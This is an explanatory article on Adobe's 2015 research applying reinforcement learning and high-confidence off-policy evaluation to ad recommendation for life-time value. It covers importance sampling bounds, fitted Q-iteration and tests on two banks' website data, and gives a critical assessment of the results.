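# High-confidence reinforcement learning for life-time value in ad recommendation: the Adobe work of Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh

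## What problem were the Adobe researchers trying to solve?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program makes a sequence of decisions and learns from the results which actions work best in the long run. In 2015 Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh used it at Adobe, the software company, to choose ads for website visitors. Most ad systems choose ads based only on the chance of a click during the current visit. The Adobe method ranks ads by their effect on a visitor's total clicks over many visits, and it provides a statistical guarantee for a new way of choosing ads before it is used on any visitor. The fullest account is *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, which they presented at the 2015 IJCAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. They also presented a shorter version, *Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time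 Value Optimization* (2015), at a workshop that May.

Georgios Theocharous worked at Adobe Research. Philip Thomas listed both Adobe and the University of Massachusetts Amherst as affiliations, and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh listed Adobe and INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. The same three wrote two papers on the underlying statistics that year. Thomas is listed first on those two, Theocharous is listed first on the ad papers, and Ghavamzadeh is third on all of them. Neither the papers nor Ghavamzadeh's research page describes who did what. According to that page, Ghavamzadeh was a Senior Analytics Researcher at Adobe from 2013 to 2017 and has been a Senior Principal Scientist at Amazon AGI since 2023. In a 2020 invited talk, *Conservative Exploration in Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh called the lack of any guarantee on a learned policy's performance a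 major challenge in deploying such algorithms.

### One visit at a time

Suppose a bank's home page has room for one offer and the bank has a dozen to choose from. When somebody visits, software has to choose one using the hour, the visitor's rough location and operating system, the pages they have looked at before, and perhaps an estimate of their income.

Most commercial systems in 2015 chose offers in one of two ways. Under supervised learning, engineers fit a model to past visits, use it to predict the probability of a click on each offer, and show the offer with the highest prediction. A contextual bandit algorithm also sometimes shows a less promising offer to learn about it, because the site only learns how people respond to offers it has shown. Both approaches assume that visits are independent draws from a single population. Theocharous and colleagues point out that this assumption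 removes any difference between a visit and a visitor, so ten visits by one person count the same as single visits by ten strangers.

This needs a little care. Nothing stops an engineer from giving a supervised model the information that this is somebody's fifth visit, and the Adobe team's own short-sighted system could draw on features of just that kind. What such a model lacks is any way to credit today's ad for what happens on the sixth visit. It looks backward but not forward. The authors call a policy of this sort greedy or myopic, and they argue that it becomes less adequate as more people return to the same sites. (In the bank data they went on to use, only about 5 percent of visits were repeat visits.)

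Seeing an ad can affect how a user behaves on later visits, and a greedy system doesn't account for this. In *Logistic Markov Decision Processes*, a 2017 paper mostly from Google, Mladenov, Boutilier and colleagues note that seeing an ad may make a user more likely to click on related ads later, through familiarity, or less likely, because people learn to ignore advertising.

### The problem as a Markov decision process

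The Adobe researchers model the problem as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of sequential choice, so that the calculation includes later visits. The state s_t is the list of features that describes a user at visit t. The action a_t is the ad the site shows on that visit, and the reward r_t is 1 if the user clicks on the ad and 0 otherwise. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and the ad. Nobody knows these probabilities, because they depend on how people behave.

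A Markov model assumes that the past affects the future only through the present state. Someone who has ignored the same mortgage offer six times presumably differs from a newcomer, so the state has to include that history. The Adobe features therefore include a counter for each offer, the number of visits and clicks so far, and the time since the last visit and the last click. They also include location, time of day, interest scores derived from the pages a person has viewed, and demographic variables such as age and home value. Whether these features are enough is a matter of judgement. Mladenov and colleagues think that the features advertisers already use to predict clicks typically summarise a user's history well enough for some forms of long-term modelling, though they also consider the choice of features a key challenge.

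A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of showing ad a to a user in state s. One user's whole history under a policy, with every state, ad and click in order, is a trajectory. Visitors are still independent of one another in this model, but the visits within a trajectory are not. The authors cap its length at T visits, and in the workshop version they set T to 20, because their data rarely held anyone with more. The return of a trajectory is its sum of clicks, with later clicks discounted:

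R(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the authors used 0.9 in their experiments. A click on the first visit then counts as 1, a click on the second as 0.9 and a click on the third as 0.81. A policy that is certain to get one click, on the seventh visit (worth 0.53), is better than one that has an even chance of a click on the first visit, after which the user never returns (worth 0.5). If the certain click comes on the eighth visit, it is worth only 0.48, and the other policy is better. The discount depends on the number of visits and not the time between them, so a click on the second visit counts the same whether that visit comes an hour or a month after the first.

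The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, ρ(π) = E[R(τ) | π]. The authors describe ρ(π) as the expected total number of clicks per user, which is accurate only when γ is 1. When γ is 0.9, earlier clicks count for more than later ones.

### Two ways to keep score

Two measures of success reflect the difference between the greedy and the long-term view. Click-through rate (CTR) is the number of clicks divided by the number of visits. Life-time value (LTV), in these papers, is the number of clicks divided by the number of visitors. The formal definitions multiply both by 100, but the worked example leaves this factor out.

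That example is a drawing of two imaginary policies. Under the first, every user visits once and half of them click, so CTR and LTV are both 0.5. Under the second, four users make 17 visits in total and click six times, mostly towards the end. CTR is 6/17, or about 0.35, and LTV is 6/4, or 1.5. A manager who ranks the policies by CTR will pick the first, even though the second yields three times as many clicks from the same number of people.

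The reversal occurs because LTV equals CTR multiplied by the average number of visits per visitor, which is 1 under the first policy and 4.25 under the second. The second policy gets fewer clicks per visit but more clicks per visitor. LTV can never be lower than CTR on the same data, since visitors cannot outnumber visits, and the two are equal if nobody comes back. An LTV higher than CTR therefore doesn't show that a policy is good. Comparing its LTV with another policy's is more informative.

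Theocharous and colleagues use a car maker's website as an example. One strategy is to show every visitor a discount on a car immediately, which they either accept or leave. Another is to lead visitors through a sales funnel, starting with an attractive finance offer, then a good deal from the service department, and finally the discount. The researchers expect the slower approach to bring people back more often and to produce more clicks per customer and more purchases. The crucial insight, they say, is that the policy can change how many times a user returns. This is the main problem with using CTR to evaluate long-term policies, because the policy partly determines CTR's denominator, the number of visits.

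The car site is a thought experiment, and it supports a weaker conclusion than the researchers first drew from it. In the workshop version they concluded that LTV is a better metric than CTR for evaluating ad policies, but in the conference paper they changed this to "potentially a better metric". According to the drawing's caption, the second policy brings in more revenue, but the reward is 1 for any click. A click on the finance offer therefore counts as much as a click on the final discount, and a purchase adds nothing beyond the click that led to it. A policy could score very well by keeping people clicking without selling any cars. In marketing, customer lifetime value usually means the discounted profit a firm expects from a customer. The Adobe team maximised something closer to long-run engagement with ads, which may or may not track profit.

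### Two obstacles

If users do behave as in the car example, the case for reinforcement learning is easy to make. The researchers saw two obstacles to using it. The first was computing a good long-term policy at scale when the site describes each user by many features. The second was judging such a policy without running it.

The second is harder than it sounds. A company that wants to compare two web pages normally runs an A/B test, in which some visitors get the new version and the rest get the old. Testing a long-term policy this way is costly, and a bad policy would affect real customers. The company can instead estimate the new policy's performance from records collected under an old one, which researchers call off-policy evaluation. Good techniques already existed for greedy policies, because each logged visit stands alone and an analyst can reweight it to account for the new policy's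 different choices. Sequences of visits are much harder to handle. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, a later review of the Adobe work, that a recommendation can affect how a user responds to all future recommendations. If the old policy drove people away after one visit, the logs don't show what they would have done on a fourth.

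The team used the old records to compute a lower bound on the new policy's performance that holds with a chosen level of confidence. Their procedure takes the historical data, a baseline level of performance, a confidence level and the new policy, and returns "yes" if the new policy beats the baseline at that confidence. If it doesn't return "yes", that doesn't show the policy is worse, since there may be too little data to tell. The researchers expected the test to help with their first obstacle too, because it lets an engineer compare candidate policies, choose among sets of features and tune the learning algorithm without touching the live site.

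### Why not a simulator?

Applying sequential decision theory to customers was not new, as marketing scholars had been modelling customer relationships as Markov chains since at least 2000. Theocharous and colleagues describe this literature as experiments with toy examples. That seems a little harsh for one of the three works they cite, a prize-winning case study at the airline Finnair.

The Adobe researchers name a 2002 study by Edwin Pednault, Naoki Abe and Bianca Zadrozny as their direct forerunner. That study applied reinforcement learning to about two years of a charity's monthly appeals and found that policies aimed at total donations over time did better than policies that optimised each appeal separately. (The appeals were direct mail sent on behalf of a veterans' organisation, as the UCI KDD Archive's *KDD Cup 1998 Data* makes clear, not email as the Adobe paper says.) The donation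 records were real, but the comparison of policies relied on heuristic simulators, software that stood in for the donors. Silver, Newnham and colleagues (2013), in *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning from Customer Interactions*, addressed a different problem, which was how a company that deals with many customers at once can use what it learns from one customer on the next before either sequence of interactions is complete. They tested their algorithms on simulated web and email interactions generated from 300,000 customer records, and they offered no guarantee of performance.

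Theocharous had worked on a simulator with Assaf Hallak in 2013. They explain how such a simulator works in *System identification framework* (Theocharous and Hallak, 2020), a patent filed in March 2014. The software assigns each user feature a type, and each type has its own rule for what happens after an ad. Demographic values stay the same, the counter for the offer just shown goes up by one, and the time since the last click grows until a new click resets it. The program draws less predictable quantities, such as the wait until the next visit, at random from a distribution. It predicts the rest with regression trees, which split the data into ever smaller groups and make one prediction for each. The simulated user, with updated features, then receives the next offer. The reward in this design could include the purchase price, which the 2015 papers leave out.

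Theocharous and Hallak also remark in the patent that random variables, such as the time between visits, may be the hardest features to simulate. This suggests a weakness in the approach, because the two policies in the drawing differ in when and whether people come back. Errors in simulating those returns also carry forward, since each simulated visit starts from the result of the one before. And a policy trained in a simulator may score well there because of the simulator's mistakes.

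The Adobe team based their evaluation on recorded trajectories rather than a model of the user because, as they wrote in 2015, accurate simulators are notoriously hard to learn, especially for ad recommendation. They cited no evidence for this, though some existed. Abe, Pednault and colleagues (2002) had compared methods that learn directly from customer data with indirect methods that go through a simulation. They found that the indirect methods could do better when nearly perfect modelling was possible but tended to degrade under more realistic conditions.

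## How can a new policy be given a guaranteed minimum before it is used?

To judge a new ad policy from old records, a company has to correct for the fact that a different policy chose the ads. Researchers call the old policy the behaviour policy, π_b, and the new one the evaluation policy, π_e. The Adobe team used importance sampling, a reweighting technique, to estimate from each user's record how well π_e would do. From these estimates they computed the lower bound, which holds with confidence 1 − δ. The approach takes its name from *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015).

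### Reweighting the old records

The expected return of the evaluation policy is a sum over every possible trajectory τ of its probability times its return:

ρ(π_e) = Σ Pr(τ|π_e) R(τ)

The trajectories in the records occurred with the probabilities Pr(τ|π_b) instead. Multiplying and dividing each term by Pr(τ|π_b) gives

ρ(π_e) = Σ Pr(τ|π_b) × [Pr(τ|π_e) / Pr(τ|π_b)] × R(τ)

The right-hand side is the average, over users of the old policy, of the return times the ratio in brackets. Multiplying a recorded return by that ratio therefore gives an estimate that may be far off for any one user but is unbiased, meaning its expected value is exactly ρ(π_e).

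The company cannot calculate the probability of a trajectory, but it can calculate the ratio. Each probability is a long product: the chance of the first state, the chance that the policy shows the first ad, the chance that the user responds as they did, and so on to the last visit. The factors that describe the user are the same under both policies and cancel. Only the policies' own probabilities remain, and the company knows those if it logged them:

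w(τ) = [π_e(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_e(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)]

This product is the importance weight, and w(τ)R(τ) is the importance-weighted return. The argument requires only that the old policy had some chance of showing any ad the new one might show. Thomas and colleagues prove that if the old policy had no chance of showing some of those ads, the estimate is too low on average, so a lower bound computed from it still holds.

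The ordinary weight is wasteful. A click on the second visit cannot depend on the ad shown on the fifth, yet the fifth ratio multiplies it anyway. In most of their experiments Theocharous and colleagues used a per-step version, which weights each click only by the ratios up to that visit:

Σ γ^(t−1) r_t × (product of the first t ratios)

This is also unbiased. Under the old policy, a single ratio averages Σ π_b(a|s) × π_e(a|s)/π_b(a|s) = Σ π_e(a|s) = 1, so leaving out the later ratios removes noise without changing the expected value. The amount of noise removed depends on when people click. For a user whose only click comes on the last visit, the two versions give the same number.

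### A few users carry the average

Suppose a site shows seven offers uniformly at random, each with probability 1/7. The new policy is epsilon-greedy with epsilon 0.1: it shows its preferred offer with probability 0.9 and each of the other six with probability 0.1/6. If the random policy happened to show the preferred offer, the ratio for that visit is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. If it showed any other, the ratio is about 0.117. After three visits the weights look like this:

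| Matches in three visits | Users per 343 | Importance weight | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 216 | 0.0016 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 108 | 0.086 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 18 | 4.63 | 24.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 250 | 72.9% |

The average weight is 1, as it should be, but one user in 343 accounts for nearly three quarters of that average. Twenty matches in a row give a weight of about 10^16, but only one user in 8 × 10^16 has them, so no site will ever record such a user.

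An estimate can therefore be unbiased and still too low most of the time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), the doctoral dissertation that grew out of this work, gives an example from a gridworld, a small board of squares that a program learns to cross. About 70 percent of the 500,000 importance-weighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68. The average of all 500,000 was 0.900, which matched the true value to three decimal places.

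This long tail ruins the usual statistical bounds. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the best known, uses the average X̄ of n independent values and the largest value b that any of them could take:

μ ≥ X̄ − b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The method first rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, so the mean is already known to be at least 0. If 1,000 users of the random policy make three visits each and every return is 1, the true mean is also 1, but Hoeffding's lower bound with b = 250 and 95 percent confidence is about −8.7. With twenty visits each, it is around −4 × 10^14.

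Maurer and Pontil's 2009 empirical Bernstein bound also uses the sample variance, and its penalty for a large b shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. In the three-visit example, the bound is about −2.3. Anderson's 1969 inequality depends on the largest observed value rather than the largest possible one, but it requires all the data to come from one behaviour policy and tends to be loose when the tail is short.

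### Three lower bounds

The new inequality in the AAAI paper starts by capping. Each importance-weighted return X_i becomes Y_i = min(X_i, c), and an empirical Bernstein bound applied to the capped values gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π_e) ≥ Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n)

where Ȳ and V are the mean and sample variance of the Y_i. Capping never raises a value, so the mean of the capped returns cannot exceed the mean of the originals. Anything that lies below the first therefore lies below the second. The enormous b has gone from the formula, and c has taken its place.

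The best cap c rises as data accumulate. In the three-visit example, a cap of 10 lowers the mean from 1 to 0.30, but with 1,000 users it raises the bound from −2.3 to about 0.11. With 20,000 users it is better not to cap at all, because the bound is about 0.63 without the cap and 0.27 with it.

The proof needs c to be independent of the data used to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside one twentieth of the trajectories, use them to predict which c will give the highest bound, and compute the bound from the rest. In his dissertation, Thomas sets aside a fifth. Léon Bottou and colleagues had independently published a similar method in 2013. They used the fifth-largest weight as their threshold and set larger weights to zero, but they chose the threshold from the same data as the bound, so their guarantee is only approximate.

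Student's t-test gives a tighter bound at the price of an assumption. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent values is approximately normal. If it were exactly normal, the bound would be

X̄ − (σ/√n) × t(1−δ, n−1)

where σ is the sample standard deviation and t(1−δ, n−1) comes from Student's t distribution (about 1.65 for 95 percent confidence and a large sample). In the example with 1,000 users this gives roughly 0.30. The range b does not appear at all.

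The third method, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, estimates the distribution of the average from the data instead of assuming a normal curve. It works as follows:

1. Compute the average of the n importance-weighted returns.
2. Draw n of those returns at random, with replacement, and average them. Do this 2,000 times and sort the 2,000 averages.
3. Find the share of them that fall below the original average, and convert it into a correction for bias.
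4. Leave out each return in turn, recompute the average, and use the results to estimate how lopsided the distribution is.
5. Without corrections, the 95 percent bound would be about the 100th lowest of the 2,000 averages. Use the two corrections to move that position up or down, and read off the bound there.

Resampling is limited because it cannot draw a value the records don't contain. If no user in the log matched three times, none of the 2,000 averages will include such a user.

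### What "safe" means

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, call a learning algorithm safe if the probability that it proposes a policy that performs below a chosen baseline is at most δ. This guarantee may assume only that the decision-process model fits, which includes users continuing to behave as they did in the records. An algorithm is semi-safe if its guarantee also relies on an assumption that is reasonable but false. Algorithms that use the capped inequality are safe, and those that use the t-test or BCa are semi-safe.

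"Safe" here means only that the policy is unlikely to perform worse than the baseline. Performance is an average of clicks over all users, so a safe policy could still show misleading ads, or serve one group of customers badly while getting more clicks from the rest.

A 95 percent confidence level means that, over many possible sets of records, the procedure would give a lower bound above the policy's true performance at most 5 percent of the time. Thomas imagines a researcher who computes a 95 percent lower bound of 0.8 and wrongly tells an executive that the policy will achieve at least 0.8 with probability 0.95. The policy's performance is a fixed number, so it is either at least 0.8 or below it.

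### How the bounds did in tests

Thomas and colleagues first compared the inequalities on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain the speed to climb another. They generated 100,000 trajectories with a mediocre policy and used them to evaluate a different one. The average importance-weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, although values above a billion were possible.

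| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| New inequality | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The new bound was about four fifths of the estimate, and only Anderson's inequality gave a bound close to it. The best cap was around 100.

A lower bound should also exceed the true value no more often than the permitted error rate. Thomas and colleagues checked this on samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, which is lopsided, with a known mean. They used 100,000 repetitions and a permitted error rate of 5 percent. The new inequality never gave a bound above the true mean. The t-test erred too rarely with small samples and approached 5 percent as the samples grew, while BCa stayed near 5 percent throughout. In a run with a million repetitions, Thomas found that BCa's error rate was slightly above 5 percent. The team argued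 that this was tolerable because medical researchers routinely rely on BCa.

The gamma test is mild, however, because that distribution's standard deviation is about 0.7 times its mean, while for the three-visit weights in the table above it is 13.5 times the mean. Thomas also found that BCa can do much worse when combined with a weighted form of importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights. With little data, this estimate mostly reflects the old policy's performance, so when the new policy was worse and trajectories were few, the bound was too high far more than 5 percent of the time. It seldom rose above the old policy's performance, though, so it would rarely have led anyone to switch to a worse policy.

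The AAAI paper also includes a marketing study. The team fitted a simulator to data from a Fortune 50 company's website, which had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. They distrusted simulators, but checking the bound required knowing a policy's true performance, which a simulator can provide. Each simulated user had 31 features, and the policy chose between two broad classes of ads. Over a million simulated users each, the old policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one about 0.086, an improvement of 12 percent.

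With 2 million trajectories from the old policy, the new inequality gave a 95 percent lower bound of 0.077 on the new policy's value. This is barely above the old policy's 0.0765, and the authors concede that the guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching. Another 3 million trajectories raised the bound to 0.0803, a guaranteed gain of about 5 percent. They then simulated deploying the new policy for a million more trajectories and report a bound of 0.81, evidently a slip for 0.081, since 0.81 would be more than nine times the policy's true value.

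The authors remark that 2 million trajectories is not many for a site with several hundred thousand visitors a day, but each trajectory in this study consisted of twenty visits, which real people take far longer than a day to make. Every simulated user apparently made all twenty, since the authors divide clicks per user by 20 to get a click rate. The study therefore could not test whether a good policy brings people back more often, though it does show that the bound can detect a modest improvement. Choosing between two classes of ads is also easier than choosing among seven offers. If the old policy shows each class half the time, even twenty matches in a row give a weight of at most about a million.

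Thomas needed less data in his dissertation. He used a simulator built for a different company, with ten visits per user, and the per-step estimator. With 100,000 trajectories, he obtained a 95 percent confidence lower bound of 0.00447 clicks per visit for the new policy, compared with 0.00432 for the policy then in use. The new policy's true rate was about 0.00496.

### Long histories

Critics object that importance sampling becomes unreliable as histories get longer. In the seven-offer example, each extra visit multiplies the average squared weight by about 5.7, bringing it to 183 after three visits and about 10^15 after twenty. Jiang and Xie (2025) state more generally in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that if no single ratio exceeds C, the guaranteed error after H visits is proportional to √(C^H/n), so the data required grow exponentially with H. This growth is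 harmless only when C is very close to 1, which means the new policy barely differs from the old.

They illustrate the waste with a problem that has one state and two actions. In advertising terms, the users never change and the site has two ads, which the old policy shows at random. A modest log is enough to estimate how often people click on each ad, and therefore to evaluate any policy. Yet if the new policy always shows the first ad, ordinary importance sampling over twenty visits gives nonzero weight only to users who saw that ad every time, about one in a million.

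The remedy is to use the states. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) estimates how common each state would be at each visit under the new policy. It then weights each logged visit by the change in how common its state is and by the probability ratio for that one ad, instead of by a product of ratios over the whole history. The estimator's mean squared error grows at most with the cube of the number of visits. Double reinforcement learning, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), combines such weights with a fitted prediction of future reward. With enough data, it is as precise as any estimator can be if both the weights and the prediction are accurate enough.

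These methods need states that are fully observed and that many users share. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that when the state is a user's entire history, no estimator can avoid exponential growth. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) gives the same warning about general-purpose methods when some of the relevant state is hidden. Its authors belong to a line of research that considers only policies close to the current one. Adobe's features, with their counters and timings, come fairly close to a full history. Two users rarely share such a state, so an analyst would need a model to generalise between them.

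A small error is also different from a guaranteed minimum. The error formula of Xie and colleagues contains quantities that a company doesn't know, such as how rare the rarest state is. The 2015 inequality contains no unknown quantities, and it remains valid when the features leave out part of what drives a user's behaviour. It is both robust and wasteful because it uses the states only to look up the policies' probabilities.

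Estimates for single visits have kept improving. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (Jeunen, 2025) combines several estimators according to how their errors correlate. On recommendation data from a fashion retailer, its confidence interval was 47 percent as wide as the best single estimator's, a reduction that would otherwise take about four times as much data. The interval relies on an assumption of normality, so it is semi-safe in the Adobe team's terms. The method does not address sequences of visits.

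Long histories can make the t-test and BCa unreliable in a way that is hard to notice. The survey reports a simulation in which 100,000 episodes gave a lower estimated variance for 64 steps than for 32. The true variance can only rise with the number of steps, but the trajectories that raise it were too rare to appear in the sample. A bound that relies on the sample's spread can then look precise because the tail is missing. The capped inequality remains valid in that case, though the minimum it gives may be too low to be useful. This was less of a problem with the banks' data, since repeat visits were rare and most users' weights involved a single ratio.

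## What did the tests on two banks' data find?

After checking the bounds in simulations, Theocharous and colleagues tested the whole method, from training a policy to bounding its performance, on records from two banks' websites. Each site showed a visitor one of a fixed set of offers.

| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | 7 | 12 |
| Recorded interactions | about 200,000, in one month | 4,000,000 |
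| Interactions under a random policy | about 20,000 | 250,000 |

On a person's first visit, the site assigned them to either the random policy or the bank's targeting strategy. They stayed with it for the rest of the campaign, so every trajectory came from a single policy. The team trained its policies on the targeted traffic and split the random traffic into validation and test sets, with no user in more than one set.

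Random traffic suits evaluation because every offer has the same known probability, 1/7 at the first bank, so the importance weights are exact. The learning algorithms only fit predictions to what happened after each ad, so training doesn't need those probabilities and can use the targeted traffic, which was at least nine times as large. But a model of one offer is then trained mostly on the kinds of people targeted for that offer, and it has to extrapolate to everyone else. Testing on random traffic can expose bad extrapolation, because there every offer goes to every kind of visitor.

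### The two algorithms

The greedy algorithm first selects features by information gain, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The team kept 20 percent of the features. The algorithm then fits a random forest for each offer to predict the chance of a click on the current visit. Each forest averages the predictions of many regression trees, each grown on a different random resample of the data. The policy is epsilon-greedy, with epsilon 0.1, and usually chooses the offer with the highest prediction.

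The long-term algorithm uses fitted Q-iteration (FQI), which Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel described in 2005. In the Adobe version it works as follows:

1. Start with the greedy forests. Write Q_a(x) for the value that offer a's forest predicts for a visitor with features x.
2. Take each visit in the training data together with the same user's next visit, and label it y = r_t + γ max_a Q_a(x_{t+1}), where γ is 0.9.
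3. Select features again, using the new labels, and fit a new forest for each offer.
4. Turn the forests into an epsilon-greedy policy and compute a lower bound on its performance from the validation data.
5. Keep the policy if its bound is the highest so far, and return to step 2 until a fixed number of iterations is complete.
6. Compute a lower bound for the best policy from the test data.

Suppose a visitor ignores an offer and later returns, and the best offer on the second visit has a predicted value of 0.06. The label for the first visit is 0 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054. If the visitor had clicked, the label would have been 1.054. FQI normally starts with values of zero, so its first iteration predicts only the immediate reward. Starting from the greedy forests is equivalent to skipping that iteration, and each later iteration extends the forecast by one visit.

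Theocharous and colleagues compute labels from adjacent visits but do not explain how they handle each user's last visit, which has no successor. If they dropped these visits, the forests learned what an ad is worth given that the visitor comes back. FQI then could not credit an ad for bringing somebody back, which was the main advantage of the slower strategy in the car example. Labelling each last visit with its own reward alone would avoid this problem.

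Scoring every iteration is useful because a later one may be worse than an earlier one. Ernst and colleagues prove that the values converge if the regression method averages the labels with weights that stay the same across iterations, as they do when a tree's splits are fixed. A random forest's splits depend on the labels, so they can change whenever the labels do. The Adobe algorithm also changes the features. Convergence is then not guaranteed, and the team reported that performance oscillated.

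The problem persists in newer versions of FQI. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), which revisits the task of swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, a policy from an earlier iteration swung the pole up more consistently, while a later one from the same training run held it more steadily. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study aimed at healthcare, also uses off-policy evaluation to choose the number of FQI iterations. The Adobe loop ranks iterations by lower bound instead of estimated performance, which penalizes policies with uncertain estimates.

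### The four experiments

The results appear as "risk plots". The horizontal axis is performance, and the curve shows the confidence that the policy performs at least that well. A curve further to the right is better.

The first experiment compared CTR and LTV for the random policy at the first bank. That policy had also collected the data, so every importance weight was 1. LTV was higher than CTR, as it must be when some people return. If 5 percent of visits are repeats, there are about 1.05 visits per visitor, so the two measures should differ by only about 5 percent.

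In the second experiment, the team applied the three bounds to one policy at the second bank. The t-test gave a tighter bound than the capped inequality, and BCa gave higher confidence than the t-test at the same level of performance. In the workshop version, Theocharous and colleagues describe BCa's advantage over the t-test as slight.

In the third experiment, which produced the main result, the greedy policy had the best bounds on CTR and the FQI policy had the best bounds on LTV. The plots are for the first bank, and the team reports the same result for the second. They give no table of effect sizes, so readers have to judge the differences from the curves. Theocharous and colleagues write in the abstract that reinforcement learning with these evaluation techniques "outperforms the myopic approaches", which is true of their results only when LTV is the measure.

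In the fourth experiment, the team varied epsilon for the long-term policy at the second bank and used the capped inequality. A larger epsilon brings the policy closer to the random policy, so its performance is easier to estimate but worse. With twelve offers, raising epsilon from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the average squared weight for one visit from 9.7 to 3.3, so the standard error falls by roughly 40 percent. The same change cuts the expected gain over the random policy by about half, because the policy shows its preferred offer only half the time. The team therefore recommends using the same epsilon when comparing two policies.

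They also describe the need for stochastic policies as a limitation of the method. Strictly, only the behaviour policy has to be random. A new policy that always shows its preferred offer would have a ratio of 12 or 0 on each visit, and the estimate would still be unbiased. But a bound computed for the epsilon-greedy policy doesn't apply to this deterministic version, so a bank that wants the guarantee has to keep showing other offers a tenth of the time.

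Only the workshop version reports how feature selection affected the results. Without it, Theocharous and colleagues saw no improvement over the random policy. With aggressive selection, they report "incredible lifts" for both algorithms, but again give no figures. They had to select even more aggressively for FQI because it had so few repeat visits to learn from. They do not list the features they kept, so it is unclear whether these included the counters of past offers and clicks. A policy needs those counters to plan a sequence of offers, but they are the same for nearly all first-time visitors.

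### What the main result rests on

Neither new policy was tested on live visitors, so every result is an estimate based on people who saw random offers. The plots compare the new policies only with the random policy and each other, not with the bank's existing targeting strategy, even though the bank had ample records of that strategy's clicks. Beating that strategy would presumably have been the reason to switch.

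It is also unclear which bound supports the main result. Theocharous and colleagues do not name the bound behind the two plots in the conference paper that compare greedy with FQI, and their 2020 review reproduces the plots without naming it. The workshop version has separate panels for each bound. The confidence axis starts at 0.1 in the panels for the capped inequality and at 0.55 in those for the t-test and BCa. The conference plots also start at 0.55 and look most like the t-test panels. The published comparison therefore probably relies on the average being normally distributed, which would make it semi-safe.

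The workshop text is not entirely consistent about whether the safe bound gives the same ranking. Theocharous and colleagues cite the capped-inequality panels as evidence that it does, but in their conclusion they write that they expect this bound to improve with more data and that the approximate bounds "seem to give clear ranking" of the policies.

The scarcity of repeat visits is a larger problem. It keeps most weights small, but it also leaves a long-term policy little to gain. The team does not report how it divided the traffic, but suppose the test set held half of the first bank's random traffic, or 10,000 visits by 9,500 people, 500 of whom came twice. Suppose also that 5 percent of visits led to a click, which is in the range of the plots. If FQI matched the greedy policy on first visits and doubled its click rate on second visits, LTV would rise from about 0.052 to 0.055. The standard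 error of the LTV estimate would be about 0.006, more than twice the gain. FQI could do better by bringing more people back, but the team does not report whether it did.

The second bank had far more traffic, but also more offers and a lower click rate. The plots for that bank run only from 0 to 0.015. If its click rate was about 1 percent, the standard error would still be roughly twice the gain from doubling clicks on second visits.

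A single click can also have a large effect on the LTV estimate. At the first bank, the random policy would have shown the new policy's preferred offer on both visits to only one in 49 returning visitors, or about 10 of the 500. At a 5 percent click rate, the expected total from those 10 people's second visits is about half a click. If one of them did click, that click's weight would be 0.9 × 6.3 × 6.3, or about 36, and it would raise the LTV estimate by 0.004. The same click would raise the CTR estimate by only 0.0006, because CTR treats the second visit as a separate visitor and uses one ratio. One or two clicks could therefore make LTV rank two policies in the opposite order from CTR. The ranking was the same at both banks, which is evidence against pure chance, but it's hard to say how strong that evidence is without click counts.

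Treating each visit as a separate visitor also makes the independence assumption behind the CTR bounds less accurate, since one person's visits are likely to be similar. The effect was small here, because even if both visits by each of the 500 returning people had identical outcomes, the standard error would be only about 5 percent too low. The effect would be larger on a site with many returning visitors, where the method is meant to be most useful.

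FQI also had more chances to find a good policy. It produced a series of policies and used the validation data to choose the best, whereas the greedy algorithm produced only one and did not use those data. Some of FQI's advantage on LTV may have come from these extra attempts. Giving the greedy algorithm the same number of attempts, with different resamples or features, would have separated the benefit of choosing among policies from the benefit of looking ahead.

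### Comparing two policies

Even with more data, having a higher lower bound would not show that one policy is better than another. If FQI's lower bound is 0.045 and the greedy policy's is 0.043, the greedy policy could still be better, with a true performance of 0.05 against FQI's 0.046. To show that one policy is better, its lower bound would have to exceed the other's upper bound, and the team reports no upper bounds.

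Using the same epsilon makes the comparison fairer. When the data come from a uniformly random policy, the ratios then have the same distribution whichever offers the new policies prefer, so neither policy gains an advantage by staying closer to the old one. But ranking the policies by their bounds is then not very different from ranking them by their estimates, and the bounds don't give the probability that the ranking is wrong.

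In work on single decisions, *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) had already noted that comparing two policies' offline estimates requires confidence intervals to tell whether the difference is significant. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a weak test, and *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends computing one interval around the difference instead. A lower limit above zero is then evidence that the new algorithm is better.

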